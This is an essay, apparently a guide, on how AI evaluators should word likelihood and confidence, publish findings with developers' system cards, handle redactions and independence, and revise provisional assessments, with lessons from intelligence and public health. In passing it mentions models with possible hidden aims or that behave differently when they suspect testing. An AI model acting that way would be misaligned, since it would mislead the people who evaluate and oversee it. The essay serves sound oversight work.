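Before anyone discusses the wording, each evaluator should privately write down a probability for the same precisely stated claim, so the team can see whether they agree. This takes a few minutes and would have exposed the problem in 1951 before publication. If the answers run from 20% to 80%, the team should look for the cause. Some evaluators may be answering a different question, or may have seen evidence the others haven't. If the gap remains after discussion, the report should give the range instead of a word vague enough to cover it.

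The claim itself needs a subject, a threshold and conditions. "The model may be dangerous" has none of these. For the model with the rising curve, the judgement could read:

"We think it likely (about 65%) that the model would score above 50% on these tasks if given 64 million tokens per attempt. We have low confidence in this estimate because no run used more than 8 million tokens and we tried only one scaffold. A week of longer runs would probably settle the question."

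The likelihood is first, with its number beside it. The confidence level comes in a separate sentence, with a reason, and the last sentence describes what the developer would gain from a delay.

When the evidence is mixed, the report should include a sentence on the evidence against its judgement. If the model failed every task that required planning over several days, the report might add, "The main evidence against this is that the model solved none of the six longest tasks." Readers who think those tasks matter most then have a clear reason to disagree with the 65% estimate.

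"We believe" and "we assess" can be ambiguous. Kent listed "we believe" as a synonym for "probable", but many writers use it only to mark an opinion. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by using such phrases only to show whose judgement it is and always stating the likelihood separately.

A number like 65% can fairly be criticised for looking more scientific than it is. A range such as 50–80% may be more honest, and the reason for low confidence should appear next to it. Leaving the number out doesn't solve the problem, because each reader will then supply a different number. Public health researchers have studied the separate question of how such openness about uncertainty affects public trust.

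### Where the comparison with intelligence breaks down

Intelligence analysts often find out later whether a judgement was right. By the end of 1951 it was clear that Yugoslavia had not been invaded, and the error about Cuba came to light within weeks. Analysts can therefore check their probabilities against what happened and see whether the things they call "likely" turn out to be true as often as they should.

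We never learn whether many claims about AI models were true. A developer may retire a model before any situation triggers its dangerous tendency. If a warning leads to stronger safeguards, a year without incidents could mean that the safeguards worked or that the danger never existed. A lack of disasters is also weak evidence of safety when the risk is small. If every release carried a 2% risk of catastrophe, there would still be an 82% chance of getting through ten releases without one.

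A later review with better information may still not reach a firm conclusion. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's private data for its November review, nearly four months after the date the Risk Report covered, but could still only call it "plausible" that the models had crossed the early warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. On this view, a scale of likelihood words has limited value, because readers must still take even a precise 5% on trust if it is based on private judgement.

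Her argument is persuasive about evidence, but the wording still matters because a release committee with a few hours to decide can't reanalyse the data and has to rely on somebody's summary. Publishing the evidence lets outsiders check that summary later.

Evaluators can also add smaller predictions that will be checked later, since a broad claim like "the model has no dangerous hidden aims" may never be settled. One such prediction is "the score will stay below 50% when we rerun the test next month with 64 million tokens". Each prediction needs a probability, a date and a rule for deciding whether it came true.

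A common way to grade such predictions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 65% forecast scores 0.12 if the event happens and 0.42 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. An evaluator who makes five predictions for each of ten models would have 50 results to average, enough for a first indication of whether its probabilities are useful. A good record of predicting test scores wouldn't prove that the same evaluator is right about hidden aims, since judging those is harder and may rest on different evidence.

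## Publishing the evaluator's findings with the system card

The developer often publishes the evaluator's judgement, and may drop caveats when shortening it for the system card. Journalists may drop more when they shorten it again. How many caveats remain depends on who writes the text, who can change it and when it comes out.

### Three forms of publication

In the simplest arrangement, the developer writes its own paragraph describing the evaluator's work. OpenAI did this for METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs in the o3 system card. Readers find everything in one document on release day, but the company that wants to launch the model decides which of the evaluator's doubts to include.

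Alternatively, the evaluator can supply the text or write it with the developer, as Apollo did for Claude Opus 4.6. The evaluator then has a say in the wording, but the developer still decides how much space the text gets and where it goes.

The evaluator can also publish a separate report, with room for its methods and criticisms. For example, METR wrote in its May 2026 review that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. A developer would be unlikely to write that in its own system card. METR released the original review together with an updated one and an appendix on the differences between them. But Opus 4.6 had been on the market for three months by then, so the criticism came too late to affect its release.

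An evaluator with little time can combine these forms by putting a few sentences of its own in the system card and linking to a fuller report published later. Those sentences have to include the main limitation, because many readers will never open the report.

### Which caveats reach the system card

The table compares what evaluators wrote about three models with what appeared in the system cards.

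| Model | Evaluator's caveat or detail | System card |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | METR expected higher scores with more elicitation | OpenAI's summary mentions elicitation gaps in general terms and omits the expectation |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo's testing should not count for or against the model's alignment | Anthropic printed this in full, in the summary Apollo co-wrote |
| GPT-5 | METR tested the version called gpt-5-thinking | OpenAI's card is clearer about this than METR's own post |

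The one caveat lost in these three cases was missing from a paragraph the developer wrote, though three cases can't establish a rule. Evaluators leave things out too. In the GPT-5 case, Sato, who worked on METR's report, agreed in an online discussion that the post should have specified the version, and pointed readers to the system card. The developer and the evaluator should therefore check each other's text before publication.

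*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* argues that the public should be able to see the object of the test, the comparison, the threshold rule, the state of the safeguards, the attack conditions and the remaining uncertainty. Checking a one-paragraph summary against these six items takes a few minutes. OpenAI's summary of METR's work on o3 would have fallen short on remaining uncertainty.

A caveat in the evaluator's own report can still reach the press. METR wrote in its post on o3 that it had relatively little time, and the publication Briefly put that in its headline.

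### From a private estimate to a headline

The estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research went through more versions, so it is easier to see where the caveats disappeared. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report with a private version that METR read. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

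When an estimate falls close to a threshold, the report should give the number. Using numbers from the private report, METR put the speed-up on one leading indicator at 1.97. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it would fit a speed-up of 1.2 equally well, and at 1.97 a tiny error would reverse the conclusion. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

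METR published its own assessment in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa describes this as the judgement of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

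One measurement behind the judgement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

| Text | Speed-up | Range | Limited to well-specified tasks? | Mentions redactions? |
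|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment | About 2 | 1.3 to 3 would be no surprise | Yes | Yes |
| Bot Mutiny's headline | About 2 | None | No | Yes |
| Radar Digital's headline | 1.9 | None | Partly ("in tests") | Yes |
| Mowshowitz's summary | Roughly 2 | 1.3 to 3, labelled a confidence interval | No | Yes |

Both headlines omitted the range, although Bot Mutiny gave it in the article. The omission is a bigger problem in Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), because its figure of 1.9 looks more precise. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) kept the range but called it a "CI" (confidence interval). Readers could easily think METR had calculated the range, when METR had only named values it would not find surprising.

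Every version mentioned the redactions, which METR had described in plain language at the top of its report and which were newsworthy in themselves. Evaluators can't make every caveat newsworthy, but they can put the important ones first and include the range in the main finding. "Between 1.3 and 3 times as fast, most likely about twice" is harder to shorten than a figure whose range appears two paragraphs later.

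### What STREAM requires

A reporting standard can make some of these omissions easier to spot. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, has 28 criteria in six groups for what developers should disclose about tests of chemical and biological knowledge. They designed it for tests with a fixed set of questions or tasks, but expect it to be fairly simple to extend to hacking or AI self-improvement.

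| Group | Criteria | What the report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat and capability, the scores that would rule the capability in or out, and an example question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, the origin of the answer key, the grading process and how well graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version, the active safeguards and the methods for getting the model's best performance |
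| Model performance | 3 | Summary scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores on the test, or another comparison and the reason for it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Overall conclusions, what would disprove them, near-term predictions, time for interpretation and notable disagreements |

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies and nothing for the rest. Some of the 28 criteria apply only to tests with human grading or only to those with automated grading, and some depend on whether the test has a human baseline. A test with human graders and a human baseline, for example, would be scored on 23 criteria.

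A developer can get half a point for ruling an ability in or out just by stating whether the score could be strong evidence either way. For the full point, it must give the score ranges, justify them, and disclose whether it chose them before or after running the test. In the standard's model answer, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence against expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score would be only minor evidence for that skill and would call for more testing.

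Three criteria in the last group matter most when time is short.

The first is the falsification condition, a result that would prove the report's conclusion wrong. Unlike a threshold, which applies to one test, it applies to the conclusion drawn from all of them. A developer that concludes its model can't help novices make a pathogen might agree to withdraw that conclusion if novices using the model completed a laboratory protocol significantly more often than novices without it. As with thresholds, the developer should state whether it registered the condition beforehand.

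The report should also state how long people had to interpret the results before release. OpenAI had six days between METR's interim report and GPT-5's release, which may be enough to act on a clear warning but leaves little time to redo a test that produced a confusing result. If the release date is fixed, each extra day of testing leaves one less day for interpretation, so readers need to know how long both lasted.

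The last of the three is any notable disagreement over what the results mean. In November, for example, METR raised doubts about whether Anthropic's models had stayed below the early warning threshold, but someone who read only Anthropic's report wouldn't have known. If a developer learns of such a disagreement before publication, it should print the evaluator's view in the evaluator's own words. Disagreements among the developer's staff count too. Anthropic's staff survey about Opus 4.6 was more informative because the system card described the dissenting answers that Anthropic later discounted.

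### How far STREAM can help

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it completely. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model is safe.

McCaslin and colleagues count only information in a single document towards the score, so a developer gets no credit for details that appear only in an evaluator's separate report. They chose this rule so that readers would have the evidence in one place. They also recommend that outside evaluators fill in the parts they know best, such as how they built the test. Both are reasons to put text from the evaluator in the system card.

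Some details are too dangerous to publish. A developer can leave them out without losing points if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party. This is a sensible compromise, but finding a willing institute during a one-week window would be difficult, so developers should find one before the window opens.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al., 2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on examples of test material and detailed lists of elicitation conditions. Without those, readers can't judge how hard the questions were or whether the developer got the model's best performance.

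Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so a typical system card would probably have done worse. But the developers published all three in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and newer cards may be better. Reed also helped write STREAM, so he knew the criteria well but was not a neutral judge of whether they are the right ones.

AEF-1, the standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is more useful here than STREAM because it concerns the conditions under which evaluators work. STREAM's 28-question checklist doesn't cover how many days an outside evaluator had with the model or who could change the evaluator's text. A report can say in one line whether the evaluation met AEF-1's conditions and, if not, which it missed. "We had eight of the 20 business days that AEF-1 describes as often necessary for substantially new systems" would tell readers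 more than "we had limited time".

### The Canadian principles

In 2026 Canada's AI Safety Institute contributed broader principles to a series by the international network of government evaluators. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the federal department that houses the institute, applies to developers, governments and independent researchers alike. At a minimum, evaluators should disclose:

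- the purpose of the evaluation and the uses it covers
- the method
- the model or system tested and its settings
- limitations and statistical uncertainty
- potential conflicts of interest

The most important addition to STREAM is the requirement that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest by describing their relationship with the developer, so that readers can decide whether they want a second opinion.

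The principles make transparency the default, with three exceptions. Evaluators should withhold datasets with dangerous content, findings that would teach people how to attack a model, and test questions that developers might later train on. Instead of publishing a dangerous dataset, evaluators can describe how they built and checked the questions and perhaps offer invented examples. ISED considers it an open question how many test questions to hold back, but thinks the share must be large to prevent contamination.

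The amount of detail should also depend on the audience. The public needs enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can receive more sensitive material, and the developer may need full details of a weakness to fix it. An evaluator with little time can write the developer's version first and shorten it for the other audiences. The evaluator should then check that it has cut only dangerous or confidential details and kept the limitations.

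ISED warns that overly rigid templates can encourage people to game them. STREAM's scoring system carries that risk. McCaslin and colleagues tried to reduce it by replacing vague questions, such as how the developer built a test, with specific ones, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key.

### Who controls the evaluator's text

An evaluator may need the developer's permission even to publish a report under its own name. At the top of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR disclosed that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. According to the post, METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review was to check for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of it.

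But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". This right mattered because METR's judgement of Sol rested partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. To the extent that those scores were private, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing the judgement. METR could still have published anything based only on public information, but readers might then have had three unreliable time horizons without METR's opinion on what they meant.

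According to Sato, OpenAI's review of METR's earlier report on GPT-5 led METR to remove details and exact wording from its assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. He said the redactions didn't affect the conclusions or tone. They still matter because METR had counted OpenAI's assurances as a reason to trust its results, and outsiders can't check exactly what those assurances were.

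More recent agreements give evaluators more freedom. In October 2026 Anthropic let six METR staff work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, but METR has the deepest access and the strongest right to publish.

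OpenAI set out its own principles in September. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that they give developers time to fix problems before an assessor publishes, and let them request redactions. The principles also define a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, with its conditions, assumptions and limits stated. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each with a defined scope of work.

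| Arrangement | What the developer can do | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Review the text and block risk conclusions that depend on private information | Publish whatever relies only on public information |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Disclose that there are redactions and whether its findings depend on them |
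| Anthropic's October 2026 terms for METR | Require narrow redactions | Publish without a veto |
| OpenAI's November 2026 agreements | Redact confidential information and request a delay | Publish independently |

A veto is the most damaging of these powers, because readers can't tell that a report is missing. A redaction does less harm if the evaluator can point it out. If a finding is made just before release, a two-week delay would postpone its publication until after the launch. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an evaluator that hopes for access to the next model has a reason to agree.

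Evaluators can also report on the redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot study of four companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and assessed whether the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's stated reasons for them were acceptable. This gives readers an outsider's opinion on the missing parts, which is much better than having only the developer's.

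### Whether the developers' reasons hold up

Developers have three main reasons for wanting some control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic argues that some information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of its training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. OpenAI wants time to fix faults before outsiders describe them.

Evaluators have a strong reason to give a developer time for repairs when they find a way around a model's safeguards, since publishing it early would help attackers. Software security researchers customarily give a company a fixed period to fix a flaw, often 90 days, and then publish whether or not the company has fixed it. Evaluators could also agree on a fixed limit, so that repairs can't delay publication indefinitely. They should still describe the fault after the developer has fixed it, because it shows what earlier testing missed.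 They have much less reason to delay a general conclusion, such as a judgement that the risk is higher than the developer believes, because attackers can't use it.

Commercial secrecy is harder to judge. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Accelerating other developers is a real safety concern, since the report was about AI progress becoming dangerously fast. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's competitive position, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more. The assessment began in August, before Anthropic announced its October terms, so it doesn't show how narrow redactions will be under those terms.

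Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He suggests that Congress demand the full version. He also infers that METR's strongest case is in the redacted part. METR didn't go that far. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. Readers may assume that withheld evidence supports what they already believe, so evaluators should state how conclusive it was even if they can't describe it.

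Other critics object to the arrangement as a whole. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic can take back. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre with some of them. Anthropic's conditions for independence include owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially. Gyges wants the standard that applies to accountants, who would generally have to withdraw from auditing someone they had dated or lived with.

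Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, which addressed the veto but not most of these complaints. The criticism about staffing is only partly fair. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, which is far more than most pre-deployment evaluations get but still a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

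Gyges is right that Anthropic can end a voluntary arrangement, and better wording can't fix that. The evaluator can at least disclose the terms and any change to them, so that the public would notice if a company withdrew a right it had granted. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. When most of the evidence is secret, another team can't repeat the work, and readers have to rely heavily on the first team's reputation.

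### What the law requires

Legal duties cover some of this ground, but they leave evaluators and developers much to decide for themselves.

Signatories to the EU Code of Practice send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model the safety chapter covers. They attach any available reports from external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their own findings. Including an evaluator's report doesn't mean the signatory endorses it. A signatory that used no external evaluator has to justify this. But the public may see much less than the regulator, because signatories commit to publishing only a summarised version of their report, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

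California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model of this kind. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The last requirement is weak, because a developer could arguably meet it by naming its evaluators and the subjects they tested, without saying how long the evaluators had or what they concluded.

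SB 53's rules on redaction are stricter. A developer may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit. It must keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In principle, that ban could cover a summary that presented an evaluator's heavily qualified finding as an unqualified statement that the model is safe, though leaving out a single caveat would rarely be enough to violate it.

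### A minimum disclosure list

An evaluator can fit the essential facts into half a page, regardless of what the law requires. The list below adds the circumstances of a short evaluation to the information that STREAM and the Canadian principles call for.

| Item | What to disclose | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | First and last day of access, the day the developer received results, and the release date | Shows how much time remained to act on the findings |
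| Working days | Days spent on setup, testing and analysis | Avoids confusion like that over o3, where "15 days" and "three weeks" may describe the same period |
| Checkpoint | The exact version tested and known differences from the released one | A finding may not apply to the version people use |
| Access | Whether safeguards were off, whether the evaluator could read the model's reasoning, and what the developer shared privately | Limits what the tests could detect |
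| Effort | Staff hours, scaffold, token limits and number of attempts | Helps readers estimate how much ability the test missed |
| Omitted tests | Tests the evaluator planned but didn't finish, and relevant threats it didn't test | Prevents readers from taking silence as reassurance |
| Review of the text | Who could edit, delay or block it, what they changed, and any payment or close ties | Shows how independent the conclusions are |
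| Disagreements | Differences within the team and with the developer | Reveals doubts that a single conclusion hides |

The evaluator can draft most of this list before testing starts and fill in the numbers at the end. It should ask the developer to print the list unedited in the system card and to let the evaluator read any paraphrase of its findings before release. Both sides should agree on the last two rows when they sign the contract, because an evaluator under a non-disclosure agreement may otherwise have no right to reveal who changed its report or where it disagreed with the developer.

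## Issuing a provisional assessment and revising it, with lessons from public health

A disclosure list records how an evaluation stood on the day it ended. Some findings may look wrong a month later, after longer tests or use by millions of people. An evaluator can prepare for this by publishing a provisional assessment, a judgement based on incomplete evidence with a stated plan for revising it. Public health agencies do this routinely because they have to advise governments during an outbreak before they know how the disease spreads or how deadly it is.

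### Judging an outbreak within days

The World Health Organization (WHO) set out its method for national health departments in *Rapid Risk Assessment of Acute Public Health Events* (2012), and its current approach still builds on that manual, according to WHO's *Rapid risk assessment* page. Once officials have confirmed that a reported event is real, a small team writes down the questions it needs to answer first. It then makes three assessments, usually at the same time:

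- The hazard assessment asks what is making people ill.
- The exposure assessment estimates how many people have met the hazard and how many of them could fall ill.
- The context assessment covers local conditions, such as the quality of the clinics and whether sick people go to them.

The team uses these to estimate how likely further harm is and how bad the consequences would be. A grid combines the two estimates into an overall risk level, from low to very high, each with a matching response. If the risk is very high, managers act at once, even at night.

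In WHO's worked example, 22 people with severe respiratory disease have entered hospital over 17 days, and seven have died. The cause is unknown, the clinics are poor and the border is 8 km away. The team judges further cases highly likely and their consequences severe, so it rates the overall risk as high. Its confidence is only low to medium, because the report came from one local health worker who may not have examined the patients. WHO stresses that a low-confidence assessment isn't necessarily a poor one, because the confidence level reflects the information available at the time. An AI evaluator with alarming transcripts from a single day of testing could likewise warn the developer of a high risk, stating low confidence, without waiting for better evidence.

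WHO's manual has its own probability words, in which "likely" covers 30–69%, compared with 55–80% on the US intelligence scale.

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) published a more prescriptive version, the *Operational tool on rapid risk assessment methodology* (2019). The team defines its questions, collects facts about the event, searches the literature and appraises the evidence. It then estimates the risk by working through yes-or-no questions, such as whether the disease is likely to spread and whether effective treatments exist. When the team lacks the information to answer a question, it chooses the answer that leads to a higher risk estimate.

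ECDC's rule lets uncertainty affect the risk rating, as Anthropic did when it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". But ECDC also requires a separate statement of confidence, so readers can see how much of the rating is due to missing information.

### Grading evidence by how easily it could change

ECDC's lead expert grades each piece of evidence by asking whether further research would change it. The team then bases its overall confidence on the grade that most of the evidence received.

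| Grade | Effect of further research | Typical basis for this level of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Unlikely to change confidence in the information | Several reliable, verified sources, agreement among experts, and experience of similar incidents |
| Satisfactory | May change the assessment | Consistent results that no journal has published, or two trusted experts who agree |
| Unsatisfactory | Likely to change the assessment | Little evidence of poor quality, disagreement among experts, and no experience of similar incidents |

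British health officials use almost the same definitions in *Assessing the quality of evidence and confidence in the risk*. The grades suit short AI evaluations because a developer can see from them which findings could change if it waited. A successful attack that two people have checked would be good evidence that the model has the ability. A null result from one scaffold, on a model that often suspected it was being tested, would be unsatisfactory evidence that the model lacks the ability.

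The "mostly" rule can overstate confidence. If six findings are solid but the release decision depends on a weak seventh, overall confidence would still be rated good. It is safer to grade each finding separately and cap overall confidence at the grade of the finding the decision depends on.

ECDC also wants at least two or three sources that agree, and is cautious about results from only one research group. By that standard, tests by METR and UK AISI would count as two sources, while two METR tests using the same scaffold would count as little more than one.

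WHO and ECDC both plan for revision. WHO's team decides at the outset how often to update its assessment, and repeats the work when new information arrives or on a timetable, which may be daily if a minister has promised regular briefings. ECDC asks for reviews at preset intervals where useful, a log of decisions, and a dated, version-controlled record of gaps and assumptions. After the event, WHO wants the agency that made the assessments to review the whole series and learn from it.

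*Towards more transparent risk assessment of communicable diseases* (2025), a Danish-led paper, evaluated past assessments and concluded that ECDC's guidelines could be stronger. It proposes common terminology, a clearer way to phrase the risk question and a method for expressing uncertainty.

### A "realistic possibility" that Alpha was deadlier

In late 2020 a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Alpha, spread rapidly through Britain. Public Health England, the national health agency, first found no significant difference in the risk of death between people with Alpha and those with other variants. On 15 January 2021, two research groups told a government advisory committee that they had found a significant difference. Within a week the committee had written a short assessment, *Note on B.1.1.7 severity* (Horby, Huntley and colleagues, 2021), which concluded that there was "a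 realistic possibility" that Alpha increased the risk of death.

The table gives the main estimates in the note. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.5 means people with Alpha were 50% more likely to die. The research groups used slightly different kinds of ratio, but these are nearly equal when deaths are rare, as they were in every row except hospital patients.

| Analysis | Ratio | 95% interval |
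|---|---|---|
| Public Health England, people followed for a full 28 days | 1.00 | 0.58 to 1.73 |
| Public Health England, everyone, updated on 19 January | 1.65 | 1.21 to 2.25 |
| London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine | 1.35 | 1.08 to 1.68 |
| Imperial College London, first method | 1.36 | 1.18 to 1.56 |
| Imperial College London, second method | 1.29 | 1.07 to 1.54 |
| University of Exeter | 1.91 | 1.35 to 2.71 |
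| Patients already in one hospital trust | 0.63 | 0.20 to 1.69 |

Public Health England's two estimates come from the same study. The first compared 25 deaths among 14,939 people with Alpha and 26 among 15,555 others. The second used the whole study of 184,414 people, after more deaths had reached the records, and compared 104 deaths with 65. The second estimate, 1.65, was within the first estimate's interval, which ran up to 1.73, so the change from 1.00 was not a reversal. Anyone who read the first result of "no significant difference" as "no difference" overlooked that it was compatible with a 65% higher risk of death.

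Four research teams had found an increase, with every interval above 1, which supported a firmer statement. But all four had used community tests linked to death records. Only about 26% of people who died had taken such a test, and only 30% of those tests could distinguish Alpha, so the analyses covered about 8% of deaths. Because the four results shared this weakness, they didn't count as independent confirmations. No one had yet found that Alpha put more people in hospital, either.

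Later work supported the warning. *Case fatality risk of the SARS-CoV-2 variant of concern* (2021), a *Eurosurveillance* study that included cases up to early February, estimated a ratio of 1.67, with an interval of 1.34 to 2.09. The Exeter group's estimate fell from 1.91 to 1.64 when Challen and colleagues published their full study in the BMJ that March. Both later figures are above the top of Imperial's January intervals, which covered chance variation in the available data but could not account for deaths not yet recorded.

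On the UK government's scale, "realistic possibility" means a probability of 40% to just under 50%, and one outcome can't prove that range wrong. But the phrase caused confusion abroad. In its *Review of “NERVTAG Paper on COVID-19 variant of concern B.1.1.7”* (2021), Public Health Ontario wrote that the committee had reported the finding "with 40% to 50% confidence", which turned a likelihood into a confidence level and could make the evidence sound weaker than it was.

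Ministers announced the finding on 22 January. The chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, said that of 1,000 infected men aged 60, the original variant might kill 10 and the new one 13 or 14, according to a BMJ news report, *Covid-19*. The later ratio of 1.67 would raise the second figure to about 17. Giving deaths per 1,000 let people see that the risk to any one person remained small, which "a third more deadly" would have hidden.

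The note is a good model for a provisional assessment, though it gave no date for the next version. Horby and colleagues included the estimates that contradicted their conclusion, said that data arriving over the coming weeks would make the analyses more definitive, and assigned follow-up work to named bodies. Public Health England, for example, was to check whether outbreaks in care homes could explain the result.

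### A separate grade for each finding

When the Delta variant arrived a few months later, Public Health England separately graded its confidence in its findings on spread, severity and immunity. The table compares the first assessment, in *SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern and variants under investigation in England* (2021), with the *Risk assessment for SARS-CoV-2 variant* (2021) that the agency issued seven weeks later.

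| Question | 7 May 2021 | Confidence | 25 June 2021 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it spread more easily? | At least as easily as Alpha | Moderate | More easily than Alpha | High |
| Is it more severe? | Insufficient information | None given | More hospital admissions than with Alpha | Low |
| Does it evade immunity from past infection? | Some laboratory evidence | Low | Laboratory evidence, but too little from patients | Low |
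| Does it weaken vaccines? | Some laboratory evidence | Low | Less protection against symptoms, especially after one dose | High |

By late June, Public Health England was sure that Delta weakened vaccines' protection against symptoms, but unsure whether it caused more severe illness. Its confidence about severity was still low when it reissued the table on 8 July. The separate ratings let readers see which answers had settled. A single overall grade would have hidden most of this. The June table also listed the research the agency wanted next, beginning with a closer analysis of hospital patients.

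In May, Public Health England left the grade for Delta's severity empty. It had recorded 509 Delta cases and no deaths, which gave a 95% interval of 0 to 0.7% for the death rate. The death rate among recorded Alpha cases was 2.0%, so a hasty reader could have concluded that Delta was milder. The agency instead reported that it couldn't judge severity, because most of the cases were so recent that patients who would later die might still be alive. The interval was correct for deaths so far, but people needed to know what share of patients would eventually die.

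AI evaluators face the same problem when harm takes time to appear. If an attacker would need two months to prepare, a week without misuse after a release is weak evidence of safety, even if users had millions of conversations with the model that week.

### "No clear evidence" of human-to-human transmission

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO published a null result that proved damaging. Its notice of 12 January 2020, on 41 confirmed cases in Wuhan, reported no infections among health workers and "no clear evidence of human to human transmission" (WHO, 2020). It also said WHO was "reassured" by the quality of China's investigation.

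Two days later, WHO repeated the finding in a tweet and attributed it to preliminary work by the Chinese authorities. The same day, WHO told reporters that there had been "limited" transmission between people, mainly within families, and that the virus could spread more widely, according to the Reuters story in KFF's *WHO Warns Of ‘Limited’ Human-To-Human Transmission Of New Coronavirus In China*. People remember the tweet, and by March the headline on Givas (2020), *WHO haunted by January tweet saying China found no human transmission*, left out the words "clear evidence" as well.

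On 21 January, WHO's regional office announced that at least some human-to-human transmission was now "very clear", as Medical Xpress (2021) recounts. Two days later, experts advising WHO heard a preliminary estimate that each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others, according to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020). Any number above 1 means an outbreak can grow.

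"No clear evidence" may have accurately described what investigators had found, but readers could not tell how hard the investigators had looked. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that the virus spread between people, and that the early investigation had a 30% chance of detecting such spread. By the formula for null results, finding nothing would lower the probability only to 41%, which would not justify a hospital relaxing its precautions.

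WHO warned that the virus might spread between people and recommended precautions while the question was open. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* reports that an independent panel reviewing the response still thought WHO should have advised countries earlier that the virus could pass between people, rather than only mentioning the "possibility". WHO could have written, "We do not yet know whether the virus spreads between people, and hospitals should act as if it does." An AI evaluator can report a null result in the same order, with the open question first, then the advice, then what the tests found.

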